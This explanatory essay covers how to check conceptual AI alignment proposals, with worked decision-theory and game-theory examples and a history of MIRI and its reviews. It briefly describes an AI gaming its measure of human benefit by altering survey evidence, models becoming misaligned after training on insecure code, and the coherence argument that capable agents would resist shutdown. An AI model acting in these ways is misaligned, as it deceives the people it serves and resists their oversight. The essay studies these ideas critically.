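# Self-taught newcomers and the rigor of conceptual AI alignment proposals

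## What a conceptual alignment proposal is and how one can be checked

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when those systems are more capable than people. Since the 2000s it has attracted people without formal training in the field who propose theories of how to make advanced AI safe, often in the language of game theory, decision theory or mathematics. Some of their ideas later became theorems, papers or experiments. Others failed, often because of the same few errors, some of which established researchers also make.

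The word "alignment" has no settled meaning. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, uses "value alignment" for efforts to make AI meet human ethical and societal standards, which requires much more than doing what a user intends. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) likens "alignment" to an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word that many groups rally around but each defines differently.

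A conceptual alignment proposal is an argument or framework for making AI safe that rests mainly on reasoning or mathematics rather than on experiments with existing models. adamShimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) divides the whole field into conceptual and applied work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual from empirical work by how people can check whether it is right. One of his empirical examples is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models (AI systems trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) became notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the training and check the result. His conceptual examples include the first proposals for AI safety via debate, in which two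 AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and attempts to define mathematically what an agent is. People have to check this kind of work mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and they don't get to see the right answer afterwards.

This definition doesn't depend on how difficult the thinking was. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. A proposal can also change category over time, as some early ideas about deceptive AI did when models became capable enough to test them on.

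Carlsmith groups mathematics with the well-checked sciences because people are fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct. A proposal full of equations can therefore look as checkable as a theorem, even when only its algebra can be checked that way. A proposal's rigor gap is the difference between how formal it looks and how much of it the author has defined, derived and tied to real systems.

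### Newcomers and the self-taught

A newcomer here is someone new to alignment research, whatever their training in other fields. A self-taught person learned the relevant field outside a degree or a supervised research post. Many people are one but not the other. Jacob Tsimerman won a 2026 Fields Medal for work in arithmetic geometry and now does safety research at OpenAI. Daniel Murfet lectured in mathematics at the University of Melbourne before he became head of research at Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. Both came to alignment as newcomers, but neither is a self-taught mathematician. Tsimerman is now an adviser to the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, and Murfet is a senior editor there. A programmer who learned alignment from blogs and has worked in it for fifteen years is self-taught but not a newcomer.

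A person can also be trained in one field and self-taught in another. A philosopher with a doctorate might write a first alignment paper that relies on game theory learned from forum posts. If the paper has a mistake, it's worth asking whether it is in the philosophy or the game theory.

### Expected utility and the prisoner's dilemma

Two pieces of theory turn up in so many proposals that it is hard to check one without them.

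Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, the expected utility of an act *A* is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent chooses *A*, and $U(o)$ is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this through for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but has something to carry, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, rain means getting wet (worth 0) and sunshine means walking dry and unburdened (worth 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

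If the three values change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the theory now advises leaving it. The advice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is hotter. The theory describes how an agent *should* choose, and it often fails to predict what people do choose.

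Game theory deals with cases where the result depends on other agents' choices as well. A payoff table lists what each player gets from each combination of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
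| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation isn't one, since either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. The exact numbers don't matter as long as they keep the order 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. This analysis applies to a game played once, and repetition changes it.

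This result follows from the table, but people don't always play as it predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the two did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this didn't contradict his claims about a single round. A hundred rounds with the same partner make a different game, and he doubted that people could reason backwards through all of it. Later experiments also depart from the prediction. *Quantal response equilibrium for the Prisoner’s Dilemma game in Markov strategies* notes that people may cooperate more often when the experimenter gives the game a social framing.

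### Four checks

Any proposal that looks formal invites four questions.

1. Does the author define the terms?
2. Does the author state the assumptions?
3. Does the conclusion follow from them?
4. Does the model describe real systems?

The first matters when two texts use one word in opposite ways. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means staying silent to protect one's accomplice. *Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma and High Frequency Trading on the Quantum Cloud* uses the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but there cooperating means helping the authorities convict the accomplice. Each usage is fine by itself, but a reader who took "rational players don't cooperate" from the usual version and applied it to the paper would get the result backwards.

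The fourth question concerns the bridge assumption, the claim that a real AI system satisfies the conditions of the formal model used to reason about it. For the table above, this means that the numbers capture everything the players care about. Suppose instead that each player values the other's payoff as much as their own. Each then cares about the sum, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. The theorem about the dilemma still holds, but it doesn't apply to these players. Whether it applies to two AI systems depends on what they want, which can't be determined from the table.

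A patient reader can answer the first three questions from the text alone, but answering the fourth requires knowledge of how AI systems work, and sometimes knowledge that nobody has yet.

### The checks applied to an invented proposal

Suppose someone on a forum defines mutual benefit as *M* = *H* × *A*, where *H* is the benefit to humans and *A* is the benefit to the AI. They argue that an AI that maximizes *M* will never harm humans, because harming them lowers *H*, and lowering *H* lowers *M*.

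The idea fails all four checks. It has some appeal because *M* is zero if humans get nothing, however well the AI does, so the AI seems to have a stake in human welfare.

*Definitions.* "Benefit" might mean what people prefer, what they need or what they would value on reflection, and IEAI's brief warns that preferences are not the same as needs or values. *H* also has to combine billions of people into one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two reasons why ordinary utilities can't be combined this way without further assumptions: an outcome has no absolute utility, and there is no common scale for comparing one person's utility with another's. Without a fixed zero, the AI's choice can change even when nobody's preferences do. If one option has *H* = 4 and *A* = 2, and another has *H* = 1 and *A* = 6, the products are 8 and 6, so the AI picks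 the first. Adding 10 to every value of *H* leaves everyone's preferences the same, but the products become 28 and 66, and the AI picks the second. The author therefore has to say where zero is before the formula can determine which option to pick. The author also has to define "harm", including whether it means harm to the average person or to anyone, and what it is compared with.

*Assumptions.* The argument depends on an unstated assumption that *H* and *A* are positive. If they can be negative, an outcome with *H* = −3 and *A* = −4 scores 12, while one with *H* = 2 and *A* = 3 scores only 6, so the AI would choose misery for both sides over a decent life for both. The argument also depends on the AI knowing *H*. An AI that maximizes its own estimate of *H* might raise that estimate by changing the evidence behind it, such as people's answers to a survey.

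The derivation can fail even if everything is defined and positive and the AI measures it perfectly. Suppose that *H* = 10 and *A* = 1 at present, so *M* = 10, and that another plan gives *H* = 5 and *A* = 4, so *M* = 20. The AI would choose the second plan, which halves human benefit and doubles "mutual benefit". The step from "harming humans lowers *H*" to "harming humans lowers *M*" works only if *A* stays fixed, an assumption missing from the proposal. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. The AI would give up a certain *M* of 10 for a coin flip between *M* = 30 and a disaster in which *H*, and therefore *M*, is zero, because the flip has an expected value of 15.

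The post doesn't connect *M* to any machine that someone could build. Developers train a language model on text, examples and ratings rather than writing a goal such as *H* into it, and then try to find out what it learned. Even a correct theorem about maximizers of *M* wouldn't show whether a given trained system is one.

A fair critic should also ask whether some version of the idea survives, and here one partly does. In 1950 Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that maximizes a product very like *M*, but first subtracts what each side would get if the talks failed: (*H* − *h*) × (*A* − *a*). It allows only deals that leave both sides better off than *h* and *a*, so two negative numbers can no longer multiply to a positive score. Adding 10 to the human scale also changes nothing, because it adds 10 to *h* as well. The repaired formula guarantees that humans do no worse than *h*,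 but without a deal, humans facing a much more capable AI might get very little. If people have 10 today and *h* is 1, the formula allows a deal that leaves them with 2. The claim "will never harm humans" therefore has to be weakened to "will leave humans no worse off than if there were no agreement", which is respectable but much less reassuring.

### Why errors last longer here

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who knew cryptography well, compared it with alignment in a forum comment to an alignment researcher. In ordinary computer science, he wrote, it is relatively easy to define a technical concept, prove theorems about it, and run an algorithm to test and debug it. He expected each of these to be many times harder in alignment. Even cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into definitions such as "indistinguishability under adaptive chosen ciphertext attack", which roughly means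 that an attacker who can get other messages of their choice decrypted still can't tell which of two known messages a given ciphertext hides. Dai said that the earliest public-key systems people deployed all turned out to be broken, although later ones built on them. He worried that alignment ideas that were only roughly right could do more harm than having none, by making people feel safe. More hopefully, he noted that public-key cryptography had also seemed counterintuitive and became workable only after a great deal of effort, so a strange, flawed idea may deserve more work.

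Attackers showed cryptographers that they were wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment often lacks an equivalent check. Science usually recovers from bad judgment through new evidence and better theories. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. But nobody can safely put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to study proxies instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents doing alignment research, but they say that human researchers also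 make undetected errors in these judgments.

This explains why a bad bridge assumption can last for years. It doesn't explain why a formula like *M* = *H* × *A* should, since refuting it by hand takes five minutes. Such a formula lasts because nobody does the check. The Alignment Journal's organizers write that a few papers on online forums attract deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular work often lacks expert review, and universities don't reward experts for the time it takes. Machine-learning conferences favor measurable gains in capability, and traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature. A doctoral student has a supervisor who must read the draft, while a self-taught author relies on whoever happens to click on the post, or on a chatbot that may have helped write it.

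MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced the journal in *An Alignment Journal*. It is an attempt to supply referees, whom the organizers proposed to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. The organizers were wary of the work that is hardest to check. When a commenter asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, they replied that a new technical journal runs a risk if it also publishes in fields with less objective criteria, but that there would be no point in a journal that left out the work that matters. The scope the editors later settled on includes moral philosophy, decision theory and game theory. They ask that a conceptual argument be "precise enough to be wrong", and they invite counterexamples, refutations, and failed attempts at formalization if the author can explain the failure.

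## 2000 to 2017: self-taught founders and the first outside reviews

For roughly its first fifteen years, AI alignment had no journal and hardly any professors, so almost everyone working on it was a newcomer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to start the field, did not attend high school or university. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later funded MIRI, credited the institute with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention. A few academics also worked on the risks of advanced AI in those years, notably the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

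Much of the early discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran. Wei Dai, the computer engineer who compared alignment with cryptography, posted there from 2002 to 2008, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. *Timeline of decision theory* dates LessWrong to February 2009, when Yudkowsky launched it as a forum about rationality and seeded it with his older blog posts. Within weeks its members were arguing about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

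They had a safety reason for this. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an AI whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Should you pay?

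| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| You would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, it is clearly better to be someone who would pay, but afterward paying loses $100 and gains nothing. A person following either of philosophy's two leading decision theories would refuse at that point. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence for. But LessWrong's article notes that a follower of either theory would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

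Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability *p*, a payer gets the $10,000 on heads with probability *p* and a refuser gets it with probability 1 − *p*. The policy of paying is better when

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 \times (2p - 1) > 0.5 \times 100$$

which holds for any *p* above 0.505. An Omega only slightly better than a coin flip would do.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a forum post from later that year, raises the obvious objection that the probability of heads was 0.5 only until Omega reported the result. Someone who knows the coin landed tails would normally give heads a probability of zero. A symmetric version of the puzzle makes refusing look worse. In this version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Payers gain $9,900 every time, and refusers get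 nothing.

Yudkowsky had not published his own theory, Timeless Decision Theory, and one forum member complained that nobody could understand the references to it. Dai had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, so in August 2009 he combined ideas from the forum with his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

Dai asked the reader to imagine being a program, *S*, which receives an input *X* (all its memories and observations) and must return an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that calls *S*, perhaps in several places. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, then every part of the world that runs *S* on *X* gets *Y*, and so does any part that runs a different program logically equivalent to *S*. An accurate predictor has to work out what *S* would return, so its prediction depends on the same computation as the choice itself. The program should therefore pick the output

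$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

where *E* is a possible history of the world, $P_Y(E)$ is its probability if *S* returns *Y*, and $U(E)$ is its value. This is expected utility with one important change. The program doesn't drop the histories that its observations rule out, which is why people later called the theory "updateless".

Dai applied this to Nesov's puzzle with an AI that starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. The difference is again $4,950, so the AI pays.

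Dai added an ordinary case to show how a program that never updates can still act as if it had learned. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the program must give the probability that each ball drawn is red. It chooses the set of answers that scores best over all possible orders of the balls. That set starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball, just as normal updating would.

In the post, Dai acknowledged two open problems. The program needs a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge what would follow from its returning one output rather than another, and he had no account of how that would work. He also did not know how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

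Six months later Dai found a bug in his program. Suppose Omega makes two copies of you, numbered 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Dai's program picks an output for the input it has received, so copy 1 has to guess what its choosing A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless.

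Dai fixed this by having the program choose a mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at its own number. There are four mappings here, and "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" earns $10 for each copy. The reverse mapping earns the same amount, so the copies must break the tie the same way, which they do because they run the same code. McAllister (2011) formalized the corrected version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The program computes the expected utility of every mapping *f*, finds the best one, *f\**, and returns *f\**(*X*) for its input *X*.

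### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who had become MIRI's executive director, developed functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to Dai's theory, and described it in a long 2017 paper. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that other things in the world may compute the same function.

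Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein also wrote a shorter paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", which *The Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. In the old puzzle behind the title, Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. You are in Damascus and could flee to Aleppo. A causal decision theorist who plans to stay expects Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but as soon as they plan to flee, staying looks better. If the trip costs $1,000, someone following FDT stays and keeps the money, since Death will have predicted either choice.

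An idea that began on a forum reached a leading philosophy journal about eleven years after Dai's post. Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that a full version of FDT would need a theory of when two algorithms count as similar, and of what would follow if a function returned something other than its actual output. Dai had left similar gaps.

Another philosophy journal rejected the longer paper. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed it, had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round. He published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Among other things, he objected to the paper's standard of success. In one version of Newcomb's problem, there are two transparent boxes. A predictor puts $1,000 in the first, and puts $1 million in the second only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking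 only the second, yet almost everyone who takes only the second leaves with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares took this to show that taking only the second box is rational. Schwarz accepted the figures but thought that people who took both boxes had chosen correctly in the situation they faced, and that the predictor had rewarded the others for being irrational.

He also described a case in which FDT seems to do worse by its own standard. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If having no children were the right choice under FDT, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. Under FDT he should therefore have children, while a causal decision theorist in his place has none and lives happily. Heighn, a forum writer who defended FDT, answered that the comparison is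 unfair because the father follows FDT whatever theory the son uses. If the father used the son's theory, the happy causal decision theorist would probably never have been born.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, made the best-known objection to functional decision theory (FDT) in a 2019 LessWrong post. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, while Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right, and she left a note telling you so. FDT recommends Left. MacAskill found this absurd, since you can see the bomb and could avoid it by paying $100.

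FDT's defenders reply with the same averaging as in Nesov's puzzle. People who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, because the predictor foresees their choice and leaves the box empty. They pay nothing and burn with probability 10<sup>−24</sup>, while people who take Right always lose $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. Both sides accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether a policy's average record can make it rational to take a box with a visible bomb in it, and I don't think further calculation could settle that.

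*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that keeps the recommendations but justifies them as cooperation with your past self instead of as a new theory of rational choice. Paying Omega then looks more like keeping a promise. This justification is also easier to reject, because a person can doubt that they owe their past self anything.

MacAskill's other main objection concerns definitions. FDT depends on which function a physical object computes, and he argued that there is often no fact about this. Suppose two calculators show the same digits, but the people who built one use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. Whether the calculators compute the same function depends on how someone reads the display. I think this objection is more damaging than the bomb case, because nobody can use FDT to choose an action in such a case until someone fills the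 gap that Levinstein and Soares acknowledged.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

MIRI had a clearer success with the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where players who can't see each other's plans both defect. In one variant, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before it moves.

Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, had studied this in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). His simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz also proved that, more generally, programs like this can achieve any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets at least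 what they could guarantee for themselves.

This solution is brittle because an extra space or a renamed variable makes the texts differ, and then both programs defect. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and four colleagues presented a sturdier one at a workshop of the AAAI, a large AI conference. They cited Tennenholtz for the existing idea of cooperation through readable code, and added a program that looks for a *proof* that the other will cooperate.

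Two such programs, A and B, may be written by different people in different styles. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that both cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let *C* be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

1. Suppose a proof of *C* exists. It contains a proof that B cooperates, so A finds it and cooperates. It also contains a proof that A cooperates, so B cooperates. Hence if *C* is provable, *C* is true.
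2. Step 1 uses only the code of the two programs, so the logical system that they search for proofs can itself prove "if *C* is provable, then *C*".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C*" can also prove *C*.
4. So a proof of *C* exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Step 3 is surprising, but its proof is short. Using a method of Gödel's, logicians can write a sentence *L* that means "if *L* is provable, then *C*". If *L* had a proof, the system could also prove that *L* has a proof, and the two together would prove *C*. By step 2, *C* would then be true. This shows that if *L* is provable, then *C*, which is what *L* means, so the argument proves *L*. Since *L* is provable, *C* follows.

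A program like A never gets the worst payoff of 0 as long as its logic proves only true statements, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will too. Against a program that always cooperates, it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5. The 2014 paper includes a more elaborate program that gets the 5. The original result allowed unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, later proved a version for programs that must stop after a fixed amount of searching.

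### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

None of these results shows whether MIRI's research would make real AI safer, and Holden Karnofsky doubted that it would. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people had repeatedly asked to assess the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised against donating. He had read most of what the institute had published and talked at length with supporters and critics, but he based the post only on public information. He also showed a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director.

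The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI a "Friendly" utility function, meaning goals that fit what people want. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had a formal argument that its design was safe, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent. He cited Dai's worry that a proof could be wrong or use the wrong definition of safety, and added that the AI's picture of the world might also be flawed. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

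His most original objection was that the institute assumed AI would be an "agent" and ignored the alternative of a "tool". Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An advanced AI could do the same for any plan by calculating which action would score best and explaining the result instead of carrying it out. He also thought the institute's forecast depended on a sudden jump to superhuman AI, and that its theory would most likely be irrelevant.

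Karnofsky criticized the organization just as harshly for having few impressive endorsements, setting itself few measurable tests, and showing what he saw as unearned confidence in its own rationality. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 percent of that year's budget.

Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he listed recent improvements and said he had made them without management experience, by reading expert advice, consulting people who had solved similar problems, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice before.

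Yudkowsky answered the tool argument by saying that "show the user a plan" is simple in English, but somebody has to turn it into mathematics, and that raises many of the same problems. For example, an AI that scores its reports by their accuracy might tell a patient that death is certain, and the report would come true because the patient gave up. He also argued that failing to discuss Karnofsky's solution wasn't negligence, because prominent AI researchers each had a different "obvious" solution. A system administrator commented that when one of his programs answers a question reliably, he gives it the power to act on the answer because that saves him work.

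Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this and explained why in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). In 2012 he had assumed that such an important topic must have experts, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in machine learning, and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received serious attention, and he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument against it. He had also come to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

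He now thought that no academics in any field could claim to be the relevant experts. This made him take the alignment problem much more seriously, but it didn't show that MIRI's research was any good.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had to decide whether to fund MIRI and found its work unusually hard to judge. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favored work by newer MIRI staff. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up four of the papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Separately, its program officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying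 to understand the research agenda.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the three finished papers. The academics had to estimate how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and the advisers rated how promising each paper was for AI safety.

| Paper | Academics on difficulty | Advisers on promise for safety |
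|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | About 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| Inductive Coherence | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | A couple of weeks for a junior professor, or a day or two for a competent graduate student | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

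The first paper got by far the best reception. It describes working software that lets a logical system reason about its own proofs, which might one day help a program check a new version of itself before installing it. The reviewer called it an important milestone but pointed out that nobody had yet tried the software on a self-updating program.

The other two papers deal with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that take too much computation to check. For example, the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is already fixed, so the claim that it is 7 must have probability 0 or 1 if the probabilities are consistent with all of logic. Someone who can't compute the digit would rather say 1/10.

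"Inductive Coherence" defines a kind of estimate that improves as a program thinks for longer, and proves that such estimates exist. One professor thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to care about these particular properties. The running time grew doubly exponentially, and anyone who had to stop the program early couldn't tell how close the current estimate was to the final one. An adviser pointed out that the definition left a safety problem, because a system could satisfy it and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time.

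"Asymptotic Convergence" concerns predictions whose outcomes arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a key lemma and wrote that the validity of the paper's results "cannot be established", though they suspected the proof could be fixed with considerable effort.

Open Philanthropy reported that, overall, reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. They generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

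Soares answered point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications to fill the gaps. He agreed with almost everything in the review that had called the result a day or two's work. But he also corrected a reviewer who had asked why MIRI hadn't used a simpler standard algorithm, pointing to an example in the paper on which that algorithm fails.

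He mostly defended MIRI's strategy on relevance. MIRI wasn't trying to write practical algorithms, and he considered even a doubly exponential algorithm progress because the best existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer. He cited the use of Löb's theorem in the prisoner's dilemma as an example of what MIRI could find by deliberately looking for questions that academic subfields neglected.

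Soares wrote down his predictions before the reviews came in. He gave a 60 percent chance that an academic would rate "Inductive Coherence" as "meh", and 20 percent each for "good" and "bad". That forecast was about right. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, which was overconfident.

In a forum discussion, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a MIRI representative complained that Open Philanthropy's sample had left out the one paper MIRI had written for academic readers. Soares had put the chance of a "good" rating for that paper above 40 percent, higher than for any of the others. Open Philanthropy preferred recent work by newer staff because it wanted to learn what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers on which its adviser Christiano might have collaborated.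 The selection may well have made MIRI look somewhat weaker, but it can't explain the gaps in the proof.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 for one year. It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, but made the grant partly because few people were qualified to judge the research and partly to recognize MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem.

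### Logical induction

Only Dewey and Christiano, not the academics, reviewed the fifth result, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it explained that the two poorly received papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to this result. One paper gave a method for respecting logical relations between claims and the other a method for learning from patterns, but simple versions of the two methods didn't work together. Attempts to combine them produced "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released that September.

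The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. A logical inductor is a method of setting these prices each day so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose shares in claims like "this distant digit of π is 7" keep selling for 20 cents. A trader could sell one share for each digit. The trader would have to pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so the average profit would be 20 − 10 = 10 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit as the trader sold more shares. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited like this, so they must approach 10 cents, unless some efficient strategy can predict the digits better than chance.

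Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set such prices. The program simulates a growing pool of traders, limits how much each can lose, and each day looks for prices at which the pool as a whole can make almost no money. They also showed that the one condition about traders implies many properties people had wanted separately, including long-run consistency and the ability to learn patterns long before proving them. An academic conference on reasoning about knowledge accepted a short version in 2017. The program is far too slow to use, and the theorems don't establish how long the prices take to become good, so the reviewers' complaints about practicality still apply.

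The new result did change the funder's view. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, which raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. It gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. One favorable review is weak evidence, and Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of the research on balance because of its advisers' opinions. But it now thought there was a much stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely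 valuable".

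## 2017 to 2026: coherence arguments and other errors in decision theory

Logical induction rests on the idea that nobody should be able to exploit a good reasoner without limit. AI safety writers have also used this idea more loosely, to predict how advanced AI will behave. Their argument has three steps:

1. A very capable agent will avoid exploitation.
2. An agent that avoids exploitation must maximize expected utility.
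3. An agent that maximizes expected utility will pursue its goals relentlessly, gathering resources and resisting shutdown along the way.

Writers in the field call this a coherence argument. If it worked, researchers could predict dangerous behavior from capability alone, whatever methods the developers had used.

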